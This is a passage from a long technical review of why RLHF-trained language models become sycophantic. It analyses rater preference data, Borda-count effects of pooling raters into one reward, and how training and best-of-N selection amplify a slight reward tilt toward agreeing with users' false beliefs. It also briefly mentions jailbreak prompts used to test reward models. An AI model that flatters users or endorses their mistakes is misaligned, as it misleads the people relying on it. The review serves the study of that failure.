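| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

They conclude that the preference for validation is "often largest where agreement is appropriate". This fits HH-RLHF fairly well, since its raters strongly favored agreement with valid claims and hardly favored it with invalid moral ones. It does not fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's bad justification for mistreating a colleague. For these invalid claims, Community Alignment raters leaned slightly toward the less agreeable reply.

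Neither the +23.4 margin for Chatbot Arena nor the −2.3 margin for Community Alignment is precise. The researchers published a margin for any category with more than 100 comparisons, but they do not give the sizes of these categories. With only about 100 comparisons, a margin would be uncertain by ten points or more in either direction. The Chatbot Arena figure probably reflects a real preference of uncertain strength, while the true margin for Community Alignment could easily be zero.

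Raters generally favored agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The grader rated a user's openness as low if the user sounded defensive, sought validation or treated the matter as settled, and as high if the user invited criticism. For valid claims, raters favored agreement by 21.8 points at low openness and 13.4 at high openness in Chatbot Arena, 19.3 and 13.9 in HH-RLHF, and 8.6 and 3.2 in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but welcomed criticism, raters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points. One exception to the general pattern was unverifiable claims in HH-RLHF, where raters favored agreement less at low openness (5.6 points) than at high openness (8.4).

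This pattern has at least two explanations. Defensive users who vote on their own conversations may prefer the reply that supports them. Raters judging someone else's conversation may think that a defensive person needs a gentler answer. Both would produce the same labels, although raters in the second case might want blunt criticism for themselves.

Raters were not consistently more careful when the stakes were higher. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. It stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

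### Who labels, and in what role

The raters in these datasets had different roles and were recruited differently. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of the user and chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users asking their own questions, and they were not selected to represent a wider population. Community Alignment recruited participants from several countries, including the United States, to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought more about values, while Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the reply they personally like.

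The PRISM crowdworkers, who wrote most of the requests in the earlier ELEPHANT analysis, also scored replies on a numerical scale. They come from 75 countries, compared with five for Community Alignment, but English speakers who do online work are an unusual group in many of the 75. Community Alignment covers more languages, and only 28.7% of its audited comparisons come from conversations assigned to English.

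Community Alignment's margin was even smaller in those English conversations, at 0.7 points, so language does not explain why it is so small. Nationality is not an obvious explanation either, since the margins published for American raters in 16 categories of claim average about −1 point when weighted by size, although some comparisons count in more than one category. These raters favored the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points when a user's factual claim was invalid, but the less agreeable one by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves.

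The mix of subjects cannot fully explain Community Alignment's smaller margin. Claims about users themselves make up 37% of its examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena, but its margin is also smaller when only valid factual claims are compared.

Several other explanations remain:

- The raters may have had different tastes, or the same tastes but different instructions.
- The replies may have differed less. Seven in ten Community Alignment pairs tied on agreeableness, so raters usually had to choose on other grounds.
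- The quality of the pushback may have differed. Exactly one reply wrongly challenged the user in 14.4% of HH-RLHF pairs but only 2.8% of Community Alignment pairs. Raters who see more bad corrections have better reasons to prefer agreement.
- Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from different models. If the stronger model also tends to be more agreeable, votes for quality will look like votes for agreement.

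To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same pairs of replies to different groups of raters under different instructions. Comparing finished datasets can't separate them, because the raters, instructions, prompts and models all change together. It is therefore too early to conclude that developers can remove the bias by recruiting raters from more countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, but also checking which kinds of claims a dataset contains and reweighting it before training.

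### Labeling answers to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts assumes that raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. If they do, how often they reward agreement with a user's mistake depends on how many of them share it. Independent raters share the mistake only as often as the population does, whereas everyone who sincerely expresses it in their own prompt shares it.

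Suppose that one person in five holds a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the reply that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that reply 40% of the time. Independent raters will then choose agreement in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% of cases, and a reward model fitted to their labels will slightly favor the correction. If the users who hold the misconception label the answers instead, they will choose agreement 80% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.4 in its favor. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who labels the answers.

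The existing datasets do not test the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, but its margin is no larger than HH-RLHF's, and the two datasets differ in too many other ways for that to count against the conjecture. The crowdworkers who judged responses to the 266 misconceptions were not the users who held them, and they usually preferred the correction. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of people who believed the misconceptions and had asked about them.

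A proper test would center on such a group. Researchers could first survey people about various checkable claims and ask those who hold a false belief to write a prompt about it. The writer and two strangers, one who shares the belief and one who doesn't, would then each choose between a reply that agrees and one that corrects the belief. If both believers choose agreement more often than the nonbeliever, that would support the explanation that raters prefer replies matching their own beliefs. If the writer chooses it more often than the stranger with the same belief, people also want affirmation for themselves. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two separate groups would take about 1,600 choices from each. Training one reward model on the writers' choices and another on the strangers' would then show whether the difference carries over to the models.

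Labels from strangers might reduce unwarranted agreement and increase unwarranted pushback. A stranger is less likely to share the café owner's optimism, but also less likely to know that the owner's family will cover the rent if the savings run out.

### Raters without a settled preference

All these analyses assume that a label records something the rater actually prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often does not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers express a preference the person formed on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

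Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They examined 44 cases where the scores differed that much even though the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

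Another 14 were preferences formed on the spot. One rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Preferences about agreement may often form this way too, since the same reply to the café plan can seem supportive at one moment and patronizing at the next.

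They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, including pairs with nearly the same meaning but different wording. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Across these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

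That figure shows how much a collective judgment can depend on whose ratings the developers count, but not that the judgments improved. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep the strictest raters whether or not they are more thoughtful. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. The ratings were also of harm, not agreement, so the 18.6% cannot be used to estimate how many labels favoring flattery are unreliable.

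Purely random labels could not have created the preference for agreement in the datasets, and would make a real preference look weaker. If a fifth of the untied choices in HH-RLHF were coin flips, the other four-fifths would have to favor the more agreeable reply 61% of the time to produce the observed 59%. Careless choices could create a preference only if they leaned in one direction, for instance if tired raters clicked on whichever reply sounded nicer. The harm ratings show that inconsistent choices can lean this way, but researchers have not measured whether they do when people choose between agreement and challenge.

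Inconsistency is a bigger problem when a single label is read as one person's taste. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. But distinguishing that person from someone who is guessing requires repeated choices, and in most preference datasets the same rater rarely judges the same reply twice.

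The audits' published margins average over all raters, so a win rate of 59% does not show how many people in these datasets consistently wanted to be challenged.

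## What happens when differing raters are pooled into one reward

A mild preference that all raters share and a split between two camps can produce the same labels, and a reward model trained on those labels cannot distinguish the two. Whether this matters depends on the rule the model applies when raters disagree. Mathematicians have identified that rule for an idealized reward model.

### The Borda theorem

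Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to labels with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. For a response y, this is

B(y) = the average, over the other responses z, of the probability that a random rater prefers y to z.

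The theorem is that r(y) > r(y′) exactly when B(y) > B(y′).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = B(y).

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. In the café case, the neutral answer's score of 0.47 predicts that it beats the validating answer 62% of the time and the challenging one 72% of the time. The average is two-thirds, the same as its actual win rate. Ernst Zermelo derived this condition in a 1929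 paper on ranking tournament players.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each response that can take any value. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, because a response that never lost would otherwise get an infinite score. A real reward model has limited labels and uses the same network to score everything, so it only approximates the Borda count.

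Siththaranjan and colleagues also pooled real labels from HH-RLHF, where raters had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling produced a compromise between the two standards, but many other ways of combining the labels would have done the same. The better test of the theorem was an artificial problem with known utilities (numbers for how much someone values each response). The fitted scores in that problem closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility.

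### Opposed beliefs and shared tastes

Suppose people split evenly on whether a city should ban cars from its center, and each rater picks the answer matching their own view 70% of the time. If the prompts don't reveal what the user thinks, answers that favor the ban win 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% of comparisons. The raters' beliefs cancel out, so the two positions get equal scores.

Now suppose that users state their view in the prompt and label the answers themselves. Supporters and opponents of the ban each choose the answer that agrees with their view 70% of the time. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can fit both groups by scoring the answer that agrees with the user 0.85 higher. A language model trained on this reward will tell supporters that the ban is a good idea and opponents that it is a bad one.

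This can happen even if every rater chose the answer they thought was correct. Pooling has changed little on this one question, because separate reward models for the two groups would also have favored the answers each group chose. Pooling may matter more on other questions. Supporters' labels alone could teach a model that car bans are good, but labels from both sides fit the more general rule of agreeing with the user, which a model can apply to topics nobody labeled.

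A taste for agreement can also survive when strangers do the labeling. Suppose half of them are on each side of the car question, and all of them find an agreeing answer a little more pleasant, whoever is right. Suppose this taste adds 0.40 to the agreeing answer's score, on top of the 0.85 for a matching belief. Raters who share the user's view then choose the agreeing answer 77.7% of the time, and raters who don't share it choose it 39.0% of the time. The average is 58.3%, which gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.34, because the opposed beliefs cancel and most of the shared taste remains.

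The lead is 0.34 instead of 0.40 because the raters disagree. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for the effect. If σ is the logistic function, m is the average score gap across raters and V is the variance of their gaps, then

pooled win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive, so disagreement moves the win rate toward 50%. Here the formula lowers it from 59.9% to 58.2%, which is close to the exact figure. Symmetrical disagreement of this kind weakens a shared preference but does not reverse it.

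### How strong preferences lose weight

Pooling can reverse the result when one group feels much more strongly than the other. Suppose that 60% of raters mildly prefer validation and pick it over a challenge nine times in ten. The other 40% strongly prefer the challenge and pick validation once in a thousand times. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their win rates can be converted into score gaps:

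| | Share of raters | Picks validation | Score gap in favor of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild group | 60% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Strong group | 40% | 0.1% | −6.91 |
| Pooled labels | 100% | 54% | +0.16 |
| Average of the raters' own gaps | 100% | – | −1.44 |

The reward model scores validation 0.16 higher than the challenge, although average utility favors the challenge by 1.44. A stronger preference for the challenge in the smaller group could not change this ranking, because even if those raters never picked validation, the larger group's picks would give it 54% of all choices.

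Pooling can err toward candor in the same way, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is flattering. If the 60% of raters mildly prefer a challenge and the 40% strongly prefer validation, the reward model scores the challenge 0.16 higher, even though average utility is 1.44 higher for validation.

Intensity has some effect, because people who care more tend to choose more consistently. If the 60% had picked validation only six times in ten and the 40% had picked it one time in ten, validation's pooled rate would have been 40% and the minority's preference would have won. But a rater's influence levels off quickly as intensity grows. Someone with a score gap of 7 already picks their favorite 99.9% of the time, so someone with a gap of 70 can pick theirs only slightly more often.

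Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the effect in terms of percentiles. In their model, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses that person values no more highly, then averages those shares across people. Their example is a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

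More data of the same kind would not help. The pooled rate of 54% could also come from a population in which every rater picks validation 54% of the time, and there validation really would have the higher average utility, by 0.16. If each rater supplies one anonymous label, the two populations produce identical data, so no analysis can tell them apart. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. They start from any population, multiply everyone's preferences by ten, and add enough completely indifferent people to make the original group a tenth of the total. Average utility is unchanged, but most of the labels are now coin flips. As the multiplier grows, the labels come to carry almost no information about which response has the highest average utility.

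### Whether average utility is the right standard

The result in the table is an error only if average utility is the right standard. Shirali and colleagues argue for this standard on the grounds that a person's choices reveal only the gaps between their utilities. Adding ten points to one person's utility for every response would leave that person's choices unchanged, so it should not change the combined ranking of responses either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages meet this requirement. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person does not, for example, because adding ten points to one person's utilities can change who is worst off. Weighting everyone equally then gives the ordinary average.

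Shirali and colleagues also say that the choice is ultimately social and political, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring extreme preferences is sometimes good, because serving the people who hold the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Average utility also measures only what raters want. If enough raters craved praise, it would rank praise first even for a café plan that is bound to fail.

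Inferring utilities from choices is also doubtful. A rater who picks the challenging answer 999 times in 1,000 may care deeply about honesty, or may just find the choice easy. Developers would need other evidence of how much the answer matters to people before concluding that the 40% in the table lose more than the 60% gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the reward model does rank responses by average utility. It does so if the differences between a random rater's utility for each response and the average for that response are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution. Tastes for flattery probably violate the independence condition, because someone like Omar, who values a challenging answer more than most people do, is likely to value a validating one less. If so, the reward model may still rank responses by average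 utility, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss in average utility. They define distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users get a third of the average utility that was possible.

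In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and has nothing to do with optimization pressure. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If a person with utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses picks the better one 99.9% of the time, β is about 6.9 and the limit is about 3.5.

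The proof uses a population in which a small group strongly prefers one response. For example, one rater in ten might pick this response over any alternative 99.9% of the time, while the other nine slightly dislike it and pick it 44.5% of the time. Overall, it wins 50% of its comparisons, and the alternatives also tie with one another. The response has about 3.5 times the average utility of any alternative, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them. With hundreds of candidates, a developer could find it only by luck.

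Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count's worst-case distortion is always above this unavoidable limit and at most the limit squared, which is about 12 when β is 6.9. As β grows, the worst case rises at least proportionally. One alternative rule achieves the limit exactly.

These bounds apply when training can move the model any distance from the base policy. When the model has to stay close, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the base policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the other two responses. Training can't make the popular response common enough to matter, so the result depends on the two misranked responses. The construction requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the base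 policy produces. It is an open question whether RLHF can do as badly when they match.

Distortion measures the worst case, and pooling may do much better with ordinary populations. Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF conversations that they had relabeled with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model had no information about the types, yet its rankings agreed with the average utility in 89.6% of test cases. Simulated tastes for length are a poor stand-in for how people feel about being contradicted, but the experiment shows that a pooled reward can match average utility most of the time even when raters differ greatly.

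An average over all users can also hide a group that fares badly. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) ask in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* whether the best possible guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once if the model can tailor its answers to each user's settings and stored memory.

### Three answers instead of two

With two answers, the reward model always favors the one that won more of the labels. With three, it can rank first an answer that loses a head-to-head vote. Consider an invented set of raters for the café question:

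| Share of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 55% | validating, neutral, challenging |
| 12.5% | neutral, validating, challenging |
| 12.5% | neutral, challenging, validating |
| 20% | challenging, neutral, validating |

The validating answer beats the neutral one by 55% to 45% and the challenging one by 67.5% to 32.5%, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of more than half the raters. The neutral answer beats the challenging one by 80% to 20%. Adding up each answer's win rates gives the Borda totals:

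- neutral: 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25
- validating: 0.55 + 0.675 = 1.225
- challenging: 0.325 + 0.20 = 0.525

The neutral answer gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last, while 32.5% of raters rank the validating answer last. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these win rates put the neutral answer 0.04 ahead of the validating one, and both about 1.0 ahead of the challenging one. The fitted model therefore predicts that the neutral answer will beat the validating one 51% of the time, but it wins only 45%. The model predicts the wrong winner for this pair, the closest of the three, because no set of three scores can match all three win rates.

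In this case, pooling makes the model less flattering than a majority vote would. If "validating" and "challenging" are swapped in the table, 55% of raters rank the challenging answer first, and the neutral answer still wins. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count's general tendency to reward responses that many people find acceptable and mark down those that divide opinion. Critics of the method have long complained that this favors bland options. A bland answer avoids praising a bad plan, but it may also leave out a warning the user needed.

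Shirali and colleagues call a related effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of the time against either alternative, so they come first in the Borda count. The same numbers would apply to a population divided between people who badly want support, people who badly want criticism and people who don't much mind.

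### The responses that raters compare

The neutral answer's narrow win in the café example depends on which other answers are available. Suppose the developer's model generates a second neutral answer that differs from the first only in wording, so raters choose between the two at random. The validating answer now has three opponents and a Borda total of 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.675 = 1.775. Each neutral answer has 0.45 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.75, so the validating answer wins even though no rater's preferences have changed.

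Adding a duplicate of the validating answer has the same effect, giving each validating answer 1.725 and the neutral one 1.70. Adding a duplicate of the challenging answer instead puts the neutral answer ahead of the validating one, 2.05 to 1.90. If responses are drawn at random from a pool, which answer comes first for these raters depends only on the proportion of challenging answers. The neutral answer comes first if that proportion is above two-sevenths, or about 29%, and the validating answer comes first if it is below.

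This happens because the neutral answer beats the challenging one 80% to 20%. Without those wins, only its 45% to 55% loss to the validating answer is left. Including replies that few raters like can therefore determine which of the popular ones scores highest.

Developers usually generate candidate responses with a language model, and models tend to validate users, as the default assistant did in Naveed and Fain's tests. Such a model might produce so few real challenges that validation would come first with these invented raters. Other raters would have a different threshold, or none.

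Models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning is not robust to such near-duplicates. Adding a new response can noticeably change the scores of the others, no matter how similar it is to an existing one.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% switches the order of the other two. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

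They also looked for the effect in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then calculated Borda rankings with some options appearing more often than others. This could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

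For one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option highest, although it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely". Shifting 20% of the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

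For the other 80% of questions, the researchers found no change in the ranking. They also had to infer the strength of people's preferences from how many in each group chose each option, which requires a strong assumption. Survey answers are shorter and fewer than the replies a chatbot can give. The Pew results make it plausible that the choice of responses affects real reward models, but they can't show how often that choice determines whether validation or pushback ranks higher.

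### When the reward model follows the majority

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by whether it respects majorities. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider three such tests:

- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of raters rank first must come first.
- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other head to head must come first.
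- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking.

The Borda count fails all of these criteria, as the invented café raters show. The validating answer is the first choice of 55% of them, beats each of the other two answers head to head, and tops the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority, yet the Borda count does not put it first.

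Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF nevertheless works well in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair of responses. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, the reward model satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Every win rate is then either 0% or 100%. A response that beats all the others has no losses, while each of the others has at least one, so it must have the highest Borda count.

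The majority in this theorem is the choice of the one rater who labels each pair. If a different rater from the café example judges each of the three pairs, the validating answer wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.675, or 37%, the neutral answer with probability 36%, and the challenging answer with probability 6.5%. The remaining 20% of the time, the three labels form a cycle and no answer wins twice. The reward model follows the labels, but they identify the validating answer, which is the population's Condorcet winner, only 37% of the time.

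OpenAI has described asking one person to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. That avoids most cycles, but the winner is then the response that person likes best. For the café question, the winner would be the validating answer 55% of the time, the neutral one 25% and the challenging one 20%.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats a thousand similar business plans alike, one label on each works much like a thousand votes on a single plan, and the win rates are no longer 0% or 100%. The guarantee then probably fails, and the reward follows the Borda count again. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels.

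They also prove that developers who collect several labels per pair can restore all three properties by replacing those labels with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already do this. For the café raters, this method would rank the validating answer first, so a rule that better reflects majority preferences can also lead to more flattery.

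### Preferences about responses nobody has judged

Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that RLHF, unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, must both combine people's preferences about responses they have judged and extend the result to responses they haven't judged.

The weakest requirement of a voting rule is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one should score higher. The Borda count always meets it, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can violate it when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, even if the model has every rater's opinion on every pair. All the comparisons share the same weights, so weights that fit most of them well can get a unanimous one backward. Later work extended the result to more flexible models.

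Such a failure could favor flattery. If warm replies win most comparisons across a dataset, the reward model may give warmth a large weight. It could then score a warm evasion above a plain correction even on a prompt where every rater preferred the correction. The error would come from applying a pattern learned on other prompts, not from the raters' tastes on this prompt or from the Borda count. If the dataset rewarded bluntness instead, the same kind of error could just as easily lower the scores of validating replies.

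### Which way the error runs

Pooling can favor validation, pushback or something in between, depending on how many raters want each, how strongly they want it, and which responses they compare. Whether pooling increases flattery also depends on the standard of comparison. Compared with a majority vote, pooling made the café model less flattering. Compared with average utility, it made the two-answer model more flattering, but less flattering when the groups switched places.

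Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice gives real figures for some of these quantities. The validating assistant was chosen by 54.6% of participants. The neutral and challenging assistants got 25% and 20.4%, but it is not known which got which. Participants' second choices have to be assumed. It seems natural that most people who chose the validating or the challenging assistant would put the neutral one second. If all of them did, the neutral assistant's Borda total would be 1.25 if its share was 25%, or 1.20 if its share was 20.4%.

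The validating assistant would start with 1.09 from its own supporters and gain more from any neutral supporters who ranked it second. It would win only if more than 55% of the neutral supporters ranked it second, or more than 63% if the neutral group was the larger one. A pooled reward could therefore rank either assistant first with the same 54.6% of first choices.

That calculation gives the three assistants equal shares of the comparisons. If challenging replies were rarer, the validating assistant would need less support from the neutral group, or none if they were rare enough, because it already beats the neutral assistant head to head. The experiment also can't show how strongly anyone felt, because each person chose only once. To predict which way pooling would push a model trained on these people's choices, researchers would need to know their full rankings, how much the differences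 matter to them, and how often each kind of reply appears in the training data.

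## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

A reward model's slight preference for agreement can become a strong one in the language model trained on it. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much it grows. They take the reward as given, so the result is the same whether the preference came from the raters' tastes, from the way training pooled them or from an accident in the data.

### From scores to answers

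In their model, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from the base policy. Here β is the optimization pressure, and raising it reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Other papers on RLHF often use β for the weight on KL, so in those papers a higher β means less pressure. A β of 10 in this section corresponds to a weight of 0.1 in those papers.

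The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr), and both Z and the covariance refer to the base policy's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers. Training therefore increases agreement when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model could already give.

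The formula is easiest to follow when all agreeing answers have one score, all correcting answers have another, and the gap between them is d. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd).

Take a gap of 0.162, which is what the reward model learns when 54% of pooled labels favor validation:

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
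| 1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 49.1% | 68.4% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% |

A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 54% of the time after training with a β of 1, the same as the share of labels that favored agreement. With a β of 10, it agrees 83.5% of the time, and the 46% of labels that favored a challenge have little influence on its answers.

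A model that rarely agrees to begin with changes much less. At a β of 10, an initial agreement rate of 30% rises to 68%, but a rate of 1% rises only to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify when the base policy is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes. The models Yang and colleagues tested were already sycophantic before preference training, so training had more to amplify.

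The same arithmetic enlarges a small preference for correction. With a gap of −0.162 and a β of 10, agreement falls from 30% to 8%.

Scores vary within each group, and the highest ones matter more as the pressure rises. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in 20 is excellent and scores 2 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so light pressure favors them, and agreement rises from 30% to 47% at a β of 1. Beyond a β of about 2.9, the rare excellent corrections outweigh that advantage and agreement falls below its original 30%, reaching about 5% at a β of 5. A few unusually appealing flattering answers could increase agreement in the same way.

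### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

When β is small, the direction of change depends on the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the labels with a quantity they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair contains one agreeing and one correcting answer. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then

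B = the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all mixed pairs,

with each answer weighted by how often the base policy produces it. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the mean reward gap.

B averages log-odds instead of counting wins, so agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have the lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54.1% of comparisons. But the log-odds for the two groups are 0.41 and −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09.

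That negative gap does little to stop training from increasing agreement. Very weak training would slightly reduce agreement, mostly by removing the gushing answers. But the tactful agreeing answers still outscore every correction, so agreement starts to rise once the gushing ones are rare and β passes about 0.1. At a β of 10, agreement would rise from 30% to 96%. The mean reward gap therefore predicts the effect of the first small step of training well, but it can be a poor predictor of how the finished model behaves.

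The gushing answers have such low scores because almost every rater rejects them. Intense dislike from a minority would lower them much less.

Pooled choices also often fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, as the café raters with three answers showed. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the win rates that the model predicts for mixed pairs, and all the win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they range from 10% to 90%, an average error of 1.5 percentage points is enough to cancel the guarantee for a B of 0.162. They also construct four answers for which B is 0.32 but the gap is −0.07. The preferences in the public datasets correspond to score gaps of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, which is small enough for such errors to matter.

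### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. A larger N concentrates the choice on the top of the ranking, much as a larger β does.

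When the user receives the highest-scoring of N drafts, only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing draft outscores every correction, however slightly, the user gets a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. A model whose drafts agree with the user 30% of the time would then give an agreeing answer 76% of the time with four drafts and 99.7% of the time with 16. In practice, the scores of the two groups overlap, so the effect is smaller.

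### Tilts in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favor agreement with a mistake. The models have about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from collections of factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user doubts an AI model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

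For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

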